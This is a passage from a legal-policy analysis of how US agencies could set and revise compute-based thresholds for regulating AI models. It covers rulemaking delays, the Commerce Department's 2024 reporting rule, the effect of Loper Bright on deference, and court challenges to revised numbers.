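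Even by the Yackees' figures, about 35% of Interior's later rules took more than a year from proposal to final rule. If that stage took exactly a year, a regulator with a 15-month limit would have only three months to notice the problem, build the record, get the proposal through White House review and wait for the final rule to take effect.

### Good cause and other shortcuts

An agency may skip notice and comment if it has "good cause" to find the procedure "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Agencies call it impracticable when a statute gives them too little time, and contrary to the public interest when there is an emergency or a threat to safety. They call it unnecessary for technical corrections, or when comments could not change the outcome.

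It is fairly rare for agencies to issue important rules without first publishing a proposal. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that agencies issued 128 of the 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025 this way, as interim or direct final rules. Outside the pandemic years, they issued no more than ten a year. GAO did not judge whether the agencies' reasons for skipping the proposal were good enough. Courts decide that, and an agency that loses may have to start again.

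The good cause exception would be hard to use for routine drift in a compute threshold. The nearest precedent is probably *Riverbend Farms*, a 1992 appeals-court case that Van Arsdale and Frazier cite. It concerned weekly limits on sales of farm produce, which the government had issued under the exception for decades because it could not predict markets and weather more than a month ahead. Efficiency gains in AI are uncertain too, but they build up over months, and an agency that can see a threshold drifting will struggle to explain why it had no time to ask for comments. But the agency could plausibly claim an emergency if testers suddenly discovered that a model far below the threshold could help someone make a pathogen.

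With an interim final rule, an agency issues a binding rule first, asks for comments afterwards and may then publish a revised version. Of the 116 major interim final rules in GAO's count, 115 invited comments, but agencies never followed up 64 of them with another final rule. An interim threshold could therefore stay in force for years. The agency still needs a legal basis for skipping the proposal. Agencies claimed good cause for 82 of the 116 rules, and most of the others relied on a different exception in the APA or on a separate statute.

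A statute that waives notice and comment is the most secure shortcut, because it leaves much less for a court to second-guess. During the pandemic, Congress told the Small Business Administration to write rules for its emergency loan program without regard to the APA's notice requirements, and the agency issued 30 major rules that way. Congress could do the same for a compute threshold, or it could shorten the comment period or set a deadline for the final rule. A deadline alone does not give an agency good cause to skip notice and comment, but one too tight to allow for them might. Export controls have their own exemption, but it would not cover a domestic reporting or safety rule.

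Agencies use direct final rules for changes they expect nobody to oppose. The agency publishes the rule with an effective date and must withdraw it if it receives adverse comments before then. GAO found only 12 major direct final rules in 12 years, 11 of them energy or water conservation standards from the Department of Energy. A compute threshold would be a poor candidate, since a single objection could stop a change, whether from a developer opposed to a lower number or a safety group opposed to a higher one. An agency can publish an ordinary proposal at the same time, as the Department of Energy does, so that it doesn't have to start again if someone objects.

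### When the number moves after the proposal

An agency may change a proposed rule after reading the comments, but the logical-outgrowth test requires that readers of the proposal could have expected the final version. If they could not, they had no real chance to comment on it, and the agency must publish a new proposal and take comments again. According to Pierce, courts reject a proposal that fails to "foreshadow" the final rule. Wagner and colleagues concluded that a rule must be "essentially in final form" when the agency proposes it.

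This is a problem when the right number keeps changing. In the typical case above, 13 months pass between the proposal and the final rule. If efficiency improves six-fold a year, a threshold of 10^26 operations that was right at the proposal should be about 1.4 × 10^25 by the final rule. The agency can adopt 10^26 anyway, knowing that it is seven times too high. Or it can adopt the lower number, but then a developer with a model at 5 × 10^25 will argue that nothing in the proposal suggested the rule would apply to it. A second round of comments, answers and White House review could take another 13 months, during which the right number would fall by another factor of seven.

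The agency can protect itself by proposing a range of values, or a formula for calculating the threshold, and asking for comments on all of it. It then needs evidence to support the whole range.

### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

One federal agency has tried to put a reporting threshold for AI developers through notice and comment. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, set an interim reporting threshold of 10^26, and one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These were to apply until the Department of Commerce defined its own technical conditions.

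Commerce could collect some information without a new regulation. In January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, powerful models with possible security risks. It did this under the Defense Production Act, a law meant to keep American industry ready to supply the military. But it chose to set up regular reporting through a rule, and published the proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, more than ten months after the order. Comments closed 30 days later.

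The proposal kept 10^26 as the main threshold and left the biological one to a separate survey. Each quarter, companies would have had to tell Commerce about any training run above 10^26 planned for the next six months, and about very large computing clusters. They would have had 30 days to answer Commerce's follow-up questions. Commerce estimated that the rule would cover between zero and 15 companies and take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. It classed the rule as significant, which brought it within White House review. But a rule with so small a burden would hardly have been major, so the shorter 30-day delay before taking effect would probably have applied.

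President Trump revoked the 2023 AI safety executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. It was one of 78 Biden-era orders he revoked that day, according to Quarles' *2023 AI Safety Executive Order Revoked and What Lies Ahead for AI*. The comment period on Commerce's proposed rule had ended 101 days earlier, and Commerce had not issued a final rule.

Commerce was not slow by the standards of federal rulemaking. Its task was also easy, because it was keeping an existing number in a rule that would affect at most a handful of companies. It still could not finish in the fifteen months before the new president took office. A final rule would have been harder to undo than an executive order, which a president can revoke with a signature. An agency ordinarily needs another round of notice and comment to repeal a regulation.

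The rule would also have made the threshold harder to update. Commerce said it expected to revise the technical conditions as the technology advanced, but it proposed to write 10^26 into the text of the regulation. Each revision would ordinarily have required another proposal and round of comments. At three years per revision, an agency that began work midway through a president's term would usually finish in the next term.

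### Attempts to speed up rulemaking

The Trump administration has tried to make rulemaking faster, mainly to remove rules. Executive Order 14219, of February 2025, directed agencies to find regulations that might be unlawful and prioritize changing or repealing them. A presidential memorandum that April told agencies to finalize such repeals without notice and comment wherever good cause allowed. In October 2025 the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-36, which aimed to streamline review of deregulatory actions and explained when agencies might skip notice and comment. GAO says the long-term effect is not yet known.

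These measures could shorten White House review and, if courts accept the agency's claim of good cause, remove the comment period and the work of answering comments. They would probably help an agency raise a compute threshold more than lower one, because a higher threshold frees developers from duties and so looks deregulatory. Even an increase might not fit the push for repeals without comment, which is aimed at rules that may be unlawful, because a threshold can be badly out of date and still lawful.

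Language models can help agencies draft rules by summarizing studies and writing the long explanations that courts expect. They can also group similar comments so that officials answer each point once. Sorting matters most for controversial rules. In GAO's sample of interim final rules, the number of comments on a single rule ranged from one to over 120,000.

But faster drafting doesn't produce missing evidence or settle disagreements between agencies about what the number should be. Officials would also have to check the output carefully, since an invented study or a misread comment could give a court a reason to strike down the rule. Companies and campaigners can use the same tools to write longer and more technical comments, each of which may raise a point the agency has to answer.

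AI also cannot shorten the public comment period or the 30- or 60-day wait before a rule takes effect, and it would not by itself shorten White House review. If drafting and answering comments took no time, the fast case in the table would fall from 10 months to 4, and the typical case from 36 months to 10. In those 10 months, a threshold aimed at a fixed capability would still become about 4.5 times too high.

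## What did Loper Bright change for agencies that set thresholds?

Until Loper Bright was decided in June 2024, federal courts usually accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. They now decide for themselves what the statute means. A developer that falls under a law for the first time because of a revised threshold has good reason to sue, and it will probably argue, among other things, that Congress never gave the agency power to set that number. An agency can still set and revise a threshold if Congress clearly gave it that power.

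### Chevron deference

The old approach came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 1984 Supreme Court case. The Clean Air Act required companies to get a permit before building or modifying a "stationary source" of pollution, but did not make clear whether a source was a single piece of equipment or a whole plant. The EPA let states treat the whole plant as one source, so a company could modify one machine without a permit if it cut emissions from another.

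The Court upheld the EPA's reading using a two-step test that became standard. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question, and if so, applied Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable agency reading, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. *After Chevron*, by Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin, traces this deference to two practical reasons: judges are not experts in the field, and agencies answer to an elected president.

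*Chevron* made it easier for agencies to change how they read an ambiguous statute. The EPA had changed its reading of "source" over the years, and the Court deferred to it anyway. In *Brand X* (2005), the Court went further and let an agency adopt a new reading even after a court had read the statute differently, unless that court had held the statute unambiguous. Under these rules, an agency could have read "advanced model" to mean 10^26 operations one year and 10^25 a few years later, if both readings were reasonable and it explained the change.

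### The decision

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, fishing companies challenged a 2020 rule that made Atlantic herring boats pay up to $710 a day for observers who monitored their catch. The fisheries statute let regulators require observers on boats and named three groups that had to pay for them, but herring boats were not among the three. Two appeals courts had relied on Chevron to uphold the rule. On June 28, 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled Chevron by six votes to three and sent both cases back.

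The majority relied on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, under which "the reviewing court shall decide all relevant questions of law". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that every statute has a "single, best meaning", fixed when Congress enacts it. A court must find that meaning using the ordinary methods of statutory interpretation, and can no longer accept an agency's reading just because it is reasonable. The same rule applies to technical statutes, because the parties and outside experts can explain the subject to the judges.

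Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), an agency's view still carries weight to the extent that it is persuasive. That weight depends on how thorough and well reasoned the view is, and on whether it is consistent with the agency's earlier and later positions. The need for consistency is a problem for an agency that keeps revising a threshold. But the Court in *Loper Bright* described an agency's view as especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, and a compute threshold rests largely on such facts.

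Justice Elena Kagan had raised AI five months earlier, at the U.S. Supreme Court's oral argument in the companion case, *Relentless, Inc. v. Department of Commerce* (2024). She asked the lawyers to imagine that Congress had passed an AI law that contained explicit delegations but also left gaps, because legislators cannot see far ahead in such a field. She then asked whether Congress would want a court or an agency to fill those gaps.

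Justice Kagan, who dissented in *Loper Bright*, thought Congress would want the agency to fill gaps in a statute. Hyperdimensional's newsletter post *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* quotes a passage in which she listed questions that courts would now control, including "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" The majority replied that many gaps are accidental, and that Congress does not give an agency power by accident. Congress can amend the statute if it dislikes a court's reading, but that isn't much help when a threshold needs correcting within months.

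The hypothetical concerned the gaps between explicit delegations, though. The explicit delegations themselves were never in dispute.

### When Congress grants discretion

The most important part of the opinion for threshold-setting is a short passage on delegation. The majority accepted that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave an agency discretion. It said Congress may do this by expressly giving the agency the power to define a term, by telling it to fill in the details of a scheme, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

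One of the Court's examples of delegation resembles a compute threshold. Federal law requires nuclear companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and Congress left it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation.

Under such a statute, the court still decides how far the grant extends and whether the Constitution allows it, and checks that the agency reasoned properly. But it does not ask whether it would have chosen the same number. In *Seven County*, a 2025 case about the environmental review of a railway, the Supreme Court repeated that courts decide what a statute means but defer when an agency exercises discretion that the statute grants.

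It isn't always clear when Congress has granted discretion. Hickman and Wildermuth, in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, propose that courts look at the words that give the agency its power instead of the words the agency is interpreting. They distinguish specific grants, which direct an agency to make rules on a particular matter, from general grants, which let it make the rules needed to carry out an act, and they recognize hybrids of the two. Courts would defer to rules made under specific and hybrid grants and use their own judgment on rules made under general grants.

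This proposal is not settled law. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) lists how courts should police delegations among the questions the decision left open. But others also doubt that a general grant is enough. Judkins, a panelist quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*, said that a general rulemaking power will not trigger deference by itself. According to *A Bright Spot for Lawyers Seeking to Build on Loper Bright* (Walker and Corcoran, 2026), federal appeals judge John Bush would be stricter still, recognizing a grant of interpretive authority only if Congress had clearly connected it to a specific term or provision.

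### Three ways to write the clause

Suppose an agency sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. It later finds that models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations have the capabilities that worried it, so it lowers the threshold to 10^25 after notice and comment. If a developer with a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations sues, its chances depend on what Congress wrote in the statute.

An act might regulate "models posing serious risk" and give an agency general power to make rules, without saying who defines the phrase. Under Chevron, a court would probably have upheld a compute threshold set by the agency, because "serious risk" is ambiguous and such a threshold is a reasonable way to make it concrete.

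Now the court decides what "serious risk" means, and it is unlikely to conclude that the phrase specifies a number of operations. It would probably treat 10^25 as the agency's opinion about which models meet the statutory test. The developer can then argue that its model poses no serious risk, whatever its training compute, and that the act therefore doesn't cover it. The court would still defer to the agency's factual findings, such as what models of that size can do. The agency could also argue that "serious" is a flexible word like "reasonable". But the Supreme Court's examples of flexible wording came from statutes in which Congress named the official whose judgment counted, which it didn't do in this act.

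After Loper Bright, an agency that sets thresholds might avoid binding rules altogether. Hyperdimensional expresses concern that the decision will push agencies toward guidance and private emails with companies, both of which are harder to challenge in court.

**"The agency shall define covered models by regulation."** This wording is close to that in the nuclear example. The developer has to show that 10^25 falls outside the authority Congress granted or that the agency reasoned badly. Showing that 10^26 was the better definition isn't enough. The agency may also be able to change what it measures, for instance by counting inference compute or using a capability test, because Congress did not tie the definition to training compute.

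An agency's power to define a term has limits. Congress told the US Sentencing Commission to describe what counts as an "extraordinary and compelling" reason to shorten a prison sentence. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that favors tighter limits on agencies, the Supreme Court held in *Rutherford v. United States* (2026) that the Commission could not count changes in sentencing law that Congress had not made retroactive. An AI agency would likewise have to fit its definition to the rest of its statute. If Congress wrote the act to prevent catastrophes, a threshold low enough to cover student projects would be hard to defend.

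Suppose Congress sets a threshold of "10^26 operations, or another level the agency sets," and lists the criteria for changing it. A developer challenging a new level can't plausibly argue that the number has to stay at 10^26. The court asks whether the agency applied the listed criteria and whether the evidence supports the new level. If the agency loses, the previous level normally stays in force, which is 10^26 if the agency had never changed it before.

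This wording gives the agency the strongest legal basis for changing the number, but no power to change what is measured. The list of criteria can also limit the reasons the agency can use to justify a change. If Congress listed gains in algorithmic efficiency but not costs to small developers, an agency that raised the threshold to spare startups would be relying on a factor Congress left out.

| Wording | Who decides what the law covers | What the court asks about a lower number | What the agency can revise |
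|---|---|---|---|
| "Models posing serious risk" | The court | Do models above this level pose serious risk, as the court reads the phrase? | Its factual findings and its advice |
| "The agency shall define covered models" | The agency, within limits | Does the definition fit the statute, and did the agency reason well? | The number and probably the measure |
| "10^26, or another level the agency sets" | Congress first, then the agency | Did the agency follow the criteria, and does the evidence support the level? | The number only |

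An agency can lose in court even when it has an explicit power to set a number. In 2010 Congress told the Federal Reserve to set standards for whether the fees that banks charge merchants on debit-card payments were "reasonable and proportional" to the banks' costs. Congress specified some costs that the Fed had to consider and others that it could not. The Fed capped the fee at about 21 cents, and an appeals court in Washington largely upheld the cap in 2014, under Chevron. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the Eighth Circuit, another appeals court, has since refused to defer to the Fed and invalidated the regulation. More precise instructions from Congress on how to choose a number give challengers more grounds for arguing that the agency chose it wrongly.

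The card case also changed who can sue. The plaintiff, Corner Post, is a truck stop that opened in 2018, years after the Fed set the cap. Three days after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court ruled for Corner Post, holding that the time limit for challenging a rule starts when the rule injures the plaintiff, not when the agency issues it. As training runs get larger, more developers cross a compute threshold, and each could bring its own challenge to a number that others had accepted for years.

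### What an agency loses when it changes its mind

A statute with one best meaning gives an agency less room to revise, but a fixed meaning doesn't always imply a fixed number. The Court took the idea of fixed meaning from a 2018 case, *Wisconsin Central*, about whether stock options counted as "money" under a 1930s tax law. The Court added in that case that what qualifies as money can depend on the facts of the day, even though the meaning of "money" stays the same. Similarly, "serious risk" could keep one meaning while the compute needed to create such a risk falls.

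The agency's reason for revising the number therefore matters. If developers can now reach the same dangerous capability with a tenth of the compute, an agency that cuts the threshold tenfold is applying the same reading of the statute to new facts. It can make that argument even under the vague "serious risk" wording, if the court accepts that reading.

The agency faces more legal difficulty if it has changed its reading of the statute. Suppose it first took "models posing serious risk" to mean the most advanced models, and later decides that it means any model able to help an amateur make a pathogen. After three years, those readings would call for thresholds that differ by a factor of roughly 20,000. Under *Chevron* and *Brand X*, the agency could have switched if both readings were reasonable. Under *Loper Bright*, at most one of them is correct, and once the Supreme Court or the relevant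 appeals court has chosen a reading, the agency must follow it until the court or Congress changes it.

Many smaller choices raise the same problem. If Congress refers to "training compute" without defining it, someone has to decide whether it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data or, for a distilled model, to train the teacher model. An agency might sensibly change its answer as developers change their methods, but unless Congress has given it the power to define the term, it can't count on a court to accept the new answer.

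Even an ordinary factual update carries some legal risk, because courts disagree about how to review an agency's application of a statute to particular facts. The majority in *Loper Bright* discussed cases from the 1940s in which the Court had deferred on such questions, including whether newsboys were "employees", but noted that the Court had not done so consistently. The petition in *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) asks the Supreme Court whether courts may defer to an agency's legal interpretation because the agency applied the statute to undisputed facts. The case concerns efficiency standards for appliances, which, like AI thresholds, are technical limits set by regulation. If courts may not defer, an agency working under a vague statute could have to defend its reading of the statute again each time it revised a threshold.

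The majority in Loper Bright complained that Chevron let an agency change positions "as much as it likes". In *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, Bressman and Stack (2025) examined two decades of regulations that the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld under Chevron, and found that agencies seldom reversed their readings. Losing that freedom may therefore matter little to most agencies. But this record would be a poor guide to AI if it came from fields where the facts change slowly.

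Express delegation avoids much of the problem. Sohoni, in *Chevron's Legacy*, quotes the legal scholar Thomas Merrill's view that where Congress has delegated authority, agencies appear to keep the flexibility "to adjust their interpretations over time". Sohoni adds that Congress needs no magic words to delegate, since none of the statutes the Court cited as examples used any. But clearer wording gives an agency more protection before a judge like Bush.

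### Can Congress still hand over the definition?

In a handbook on legal definitions of AI, Aspen Digital goes much further than the decision does. It tells policymakers they must get definitions right in the statute because "they can no longer confer this responsibility to executive agencies".

Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still authorize an agency to define a statutory term. The Court expressly approved of statutes that do this, and it held that courts "must respect the delegation" if it is valid. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), written by lawyers who advise Congress, says that courts will still review delegated policy choices deferentially, and suggests that Congress may respond by delegating more expressly. Hickman and Wildermuth also reject the view that the decision gutted agencies' ability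 to regulate, though they think it changed more than the rhetoric.

The Center for AI Policy's *Supreme Court's Chevron Ruling Underscores the Need for Clear Congressional Action* (2024), published on the day of the decision, drew nearly the opposite lesson from Aspen Digital's. The group, which campaigned for federal AI safety rules, argued that Congress cannot pass a new law each time AI changes, so it has to expressly authorize a technically literate regulator to adjust the rules. The group offered wording for this from its own model bill.

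Aspen Digital has a point about how Congress often works. Legislators who can't agree on a definition sometimes leave a vague word in the bill and expect the agency to define it, which no longer works reliably. But a legislator who took the handbook's claim literally would write a fixed number into the statute without giving anyone the power to change it, and that kind of threshold is the slowest to revise.

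Congress might also try to bring Chevron back for AI alone by ordering courts to accept any reasonable agency reading of an AI statute. Hyperdimensional argues that nothing currently prevents this, because the majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act and not on the Constitution. Bamberger and colleagues are less sure, because they read the opinion as suggesting that Congress could not constitutionally take legal interpretation away from the courts. Justice Clarence Thomas also wrote separately that Chevron had violated the separation of powers. Granting an agency direct power over the threshold carries less of this risk, though the grant must still satisfy the doctrines on major questions and on how much power Congress may delegate.

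### How agencies have fared in court

Agencies have lost more often since Loper Bright, but the size of the change is hard to measure. For the period before the decision, *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) examined 1,558 agency interpretations that appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. The courts upheld 71% of them. Agencies' success rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher when courts applied Chevron than when they did not.

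Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, studied 91 cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. They counted a case as an agency win if the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if it struck down the rule for another reason. Agencies won 52 cases, or 57%, but their success varied widely depending on how the court saw the statute.

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins |
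|---|---|---|
| An earlier precedent settled the meaning | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All cases (Goodwin and Holm) | 91 | 52 (57%) |

Agencies did no better when courts considered the Skidmore factors. They won 8 of those 15 cases, and a few courts used the factors against them, for example because an agency had departed from its past practice.

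The 16 wins out of 18 are encouraging for anyone drafting an express delegation, but they don't mean that such a clause gives an agency an 89% chance of winning, because the sample is small and a court inclined to uphold a rule may also be more inclined to find that Congress granted discretion. Goodwin and Holm point to several terms, including "crime of child abuse", that courts could arguably have read as granting discretion but did not.

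Earlier figures looked worse for new rules, and a revised threshold would be a new rule. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, reviewed the first six months after the decision and found that lower federal courts invalidated new rules almost 84% of the time, while they upheld other agency actions in more than 60% of cases. Craig thinks many of those rules would have been vulnerable anyway. Several courts also reviewed the same rule on sex discrimination in education, so one rule could account for several losses.

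Government lawyers see less change. Lindsay Clayton of the Justice Department's tax litigation branch said that agencies' win rates had stayed fairly consistent, according to Thomson Reuters. Lucero (2026), in *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, reports a similar assessment of the appeals courts. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), accepts that agencies' win rate fell from about 70% to 57% and welcomes the fall as what the Court intended.

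*Deference Realities* (2026), a study of about 500,000 published appellate and Supreme Court cases, warns that comparing win rates can mislead. Agencies that expect less deference may write more cautious rules, and challengers who expect more sympathy from courts may bring weaker cases. Both would raise agencies' win rate even though the law had become less favorable to them. Win rates also exclude rules that agencies decided not to attempt.

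### State agencies

*Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute that governs federal agencies. When a state agency applies state law, that state's courts decide how much deference to give it. Hyperdimensional made this point in 2024 about SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor later vetoed. The point also applies to the laws that California and New York have since passed.

State courts have reacted very differently to Loper Bright. Craig found that the Hawaii Supreme Court strongly condemned the decision, while courts in states that had never deferred to agencies, or had already stopped, tended to approve of it. Indiana and North Carolina were still debating deference themselves. Two states could therefore pass identically worded AI laws and give their agencies quite different freedom to revise a technical threshold.

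## What else can undo a revised threshold?

Even when Congress has clearly given an agency power over a threshold, a court can strike down a new number and Congress can cancel it. When nobody disputes that power, the argument is usually about how well the agency explained its choice.

### Explaining the new number

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or capricious. In the leading case, *State Farm* (1983), the federal car-safety agency had required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seatbelts, then dropped the requirement because most carmakers planned to fit belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency has to examine the relevant evidence, address the important parts of the problem and connect the facts to its decision.

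*State Farm* concerned a repeal, so an agency needs good reasons for loosening a rule as well as for tightening one. If an agency raised a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations because most models between the two are old and harmless, it would have to explain why it didn't keep 10^25 and exempt the old models.

Under *FCC v. Fox* (2009), an agency that changes its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but it needn't prove that the new policy is better. It must explain more fully if its new findings contradict its old ones, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. In that case, the Court let the Federal Communications Commission start penalizing broadcasters for single expletives, which it had previously overlooked. In *Encino Motorcars* (2016), the Court refused to defer to a Department of Labor rule that ended an overtime exemption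 for some car-dealership staff, because the Department had barely explained the change even though dealers had relied on the exemption for decades.

Lowering a threshold is riskier than raising it because developers may have relied on the old one. A developer might plan a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of roughly $63 million in 2024 prices, to stay below a threshold of 10^26. If the agency cuts the threshold to 10^25, the developer can argue that it spent the money in reliance on the old number. The agency can weaken this argument by announcing from the start that it will review the threshold every year. It can also exempt runs already under way, but this delays the correction for those models.

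Justifying one power of ten over another is harder. Ho and colleagues' estimates of efficiency gains range from none to 50-fold a year, so after one year their evidence is compatible with leaving a threshold at 10^26 or cutting it to 2 × 10^24.

Courts are fairly lenient about this kind of uncertainty. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would release nothing harmful, though it admitted it couldn't be sure. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption and said that judges must be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. An agency that sets a threshold ahead of the trend may therefore find its forecast easier to defend than it expects.

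The U.S. Supreme Court made the same point in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). An appeals court had blocked an 88-mile railway in Utah because it found that a 3,600-page environmental study contained too little about oil drilling and refining elsewhere. The Justices reversed, saying that a court reviewing an agency's discretionary decision asks only whether it was reasonable and reasonably explained, and that agencies need room to draw a manageable line. This deference would help an agency choosing a compute threshold, since no exact number of operations separates safe models from dangerous ones.

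It is less clear how far the decision applies beyond environmental studies. The statute in *Seven County* required the agency only to write a report, and the Court contrasted it with laws such as the Clean Air Act that restrict what an agency may decide. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified existing standards, modified them or announced new ones.

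An agency must also answer good objections, even when courts are lenient about its predictions. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the EPA had set pollution limits for industry in 23 states, based on what cuts would cost across the whole group. Commenters asked whether the limits would still make sense if some states dropped out, as about half later did. The Supreme Court put the rule on hold because it found that the EPA had probably not answered adequately. An agency that derived a compute threshold from today's models would likewise need to answer developers who asked whether the threshold still made sense given distillation or reinforcement learning.

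A court may examine a revised threshold closely, as one did in a dispute over mortgage data. American lenders must report data on their loans if they make more than a certain number a year. The law firm WBK recounts that in 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) set the thresholds at 25 ordinary mortgages and 100 lines of credit. In 2020 it raised them to 100 and 200, and a group of housing nonprofits sued. In September 2022, in *National Community Reinvestment Coalition v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, Chief Judge Beryl Howell struck down the increase for mortgages but let the increase for lines of credit stand. According to NAFCU's *CFPB Responds to Federal Court Vacating HMDA Closed-End Mortgage Threshold*, the court found that the Bureau had inflated the benefits of the higher mortgage threshold and had not properly addressed its costs. The nonprofits had not proved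 the same about the threshold for lines of credit.

The higher mortgage threshold had been in effect for about 27 months, and CFPB's *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C)* confirms that the number went back to 25. Such a reversal could do more harm to a compute threshold. Suppose an agency lowered one from 10^26 to 10^25, which was then the right level for a fixed capability, and lost in court 27 months later. The threshold would return to 10^26. If the right level had fallen six-fold each year, the restored threshold would be about 560 times too high. A court can instead leave a flawed rule in force while the agency repairs its explanation, but an agency can't count on that.

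Raising a threshold also tends to attract fewer lawsuits, because the developers it frees from duties have no reason to sue. Other plaintiffs have to show that the change injures them, as the housing nonprofits did in a case about public data. An AI safety group might be able to show this if the higher threshold meant that developers no longer had to publish information the group used, but a general worry about dangerous models would probably not be enough.

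### A proxy that drifts away from the statute

An agency with express power to define a term can still exceed that power by relying on a poor proxy. Two rulings on overtime pay roughly show the limit. Federal law exempts executives, administrators and professionals from overtime pay, and lets the Department of Labor "define and delimit" these groups. Since 1938 the Department has used a minimum salary as a quick test of who really does that kind of work.

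In 2019 the Department raised the minimum salary from $455 to $684 a week. In *Mayfield v. United States Department of Labor* (2024), Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod, writing for the Fifth Circuit, upheld the increase because salary matched the jobs Congress had in mind closely enough. But she warned that an agency may not use a proxy that often gives a different result from the test Congress chose, because that would replace the statute.

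Two months later, a federal trial judge in Texas struck down the next increase nationwide. The 2024 rule would have raised the minimum in two steps, to about $44,000 and then $59,000 a year, with automatic updates every three years. The National Law Review's *Overtime Rewind* reports the Department's estimate that more than four million people would lose their exemption in the first year with no change in their duties. According to Employment Law Worldview's *Federal Court Vacates U.S. Department of Labor Rule Increasing Salary Threshold*, the judge objected that the new level screened out many people whose duties qualified, and that the automatic increases were unrelated to changes in duties.

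The government appealed, but SBA Office of Advocacy's *Federal Court Strikes Down Labor Department's Overtime Rule* (2024) noted that the next administration could abandon the appeal or rescind the rule. An agency that revises a threshold late in a president's term may leave its defense to an administration that never wanted the change.

A higher minimum salary puts more employers under a duty, so it corresponds to a *lower* compute threshold. Suppose Congress defined covered models by what they can do, and the agency used training compute to identify them. Developers could object that compute is a poor measure of capability, citing OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.5, where the more capable model probably took less compute to train. They would have more such examples the longer the agency left the threshold alone. The objection would mostly disappear if Congress defined covered models by compute, as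 in "10^26 operations, or another level the agency sets".

### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of a broad phrase, before it decides an issue of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the EPA's power to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not let it force a nationwide shift away from coal power.

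Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), by two former Federal Communications Commission officials, warned that nobody could know which decisions of a new AI regulator would survive in court, and expressed doubt that Congress could pass a sufficiently explicit bill. But if Congress does pass a clause letting an agency move a compute threshold, the authorization is about as clear as it can be. Challengers would have to argue that Congress did not mean to allow so large a change.

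Judging by the amounts in past cases, a typical revision would probably be too small to raise a major question. In the overtime case, Elrod found that a rule costing $472 million in its first year fell far short, since recent major questions cases had involved hundreds of billions of dollars. She judged the rule the Department had made, not the most sweeping one it might make later. She also gave weight to the Department's use of the same power since 1938. An agency revising a compute threshold for the first time would have no such history to cite, but it would for later revisions.

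Suppose an agency cut its threshold to 10^23 operations, which at least 324 models had passed by 2025. If compliance cost $10 million per model, a generous guess for testing and reporting, the total would be about $3 billion. That might be enough for Justice Neil Gorsuch, who would apply the major questions doctrine to rules that require billions in private spending, but it is small next to the $430 billion student-loan program that the Court rejected in 2023. The total would be far larger if developers needed permission to train or release models above the threshold.

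The number of newly covered firms can matter as much as the cost. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court considered permits for sources that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, thresholds Congress had written into the Clean Air Act. The EPA calculated that applying the permit rules to greenhouse gases would raise applications under one program from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, and the number of sources needing permits under another from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million. To avoid this, the EPA substituted a threshold of 100,000 tons for greenhouse gases.

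The Court rejected the new threshold because an agency cannot rewrite a number that Congress has fixed, even to make a law workable. An AI agency would have the same problem if a statute set a threshold of 10^26 operations and gave nobody power to change it, whether the number needed to go up or down. The Court also said that Congress had not clearly authorized such an enormous expansion of the permit programs. An agency with express power to revise the threshold avoids the first objection, but could still face the second if it cut the threshold far enough to cover developers Congress never had in mind. Scaled down, Heim and Koessler's estimate implies that a training run of 10^23 operations cost about $70,000 at 2024 prices, which many university labs could afford.

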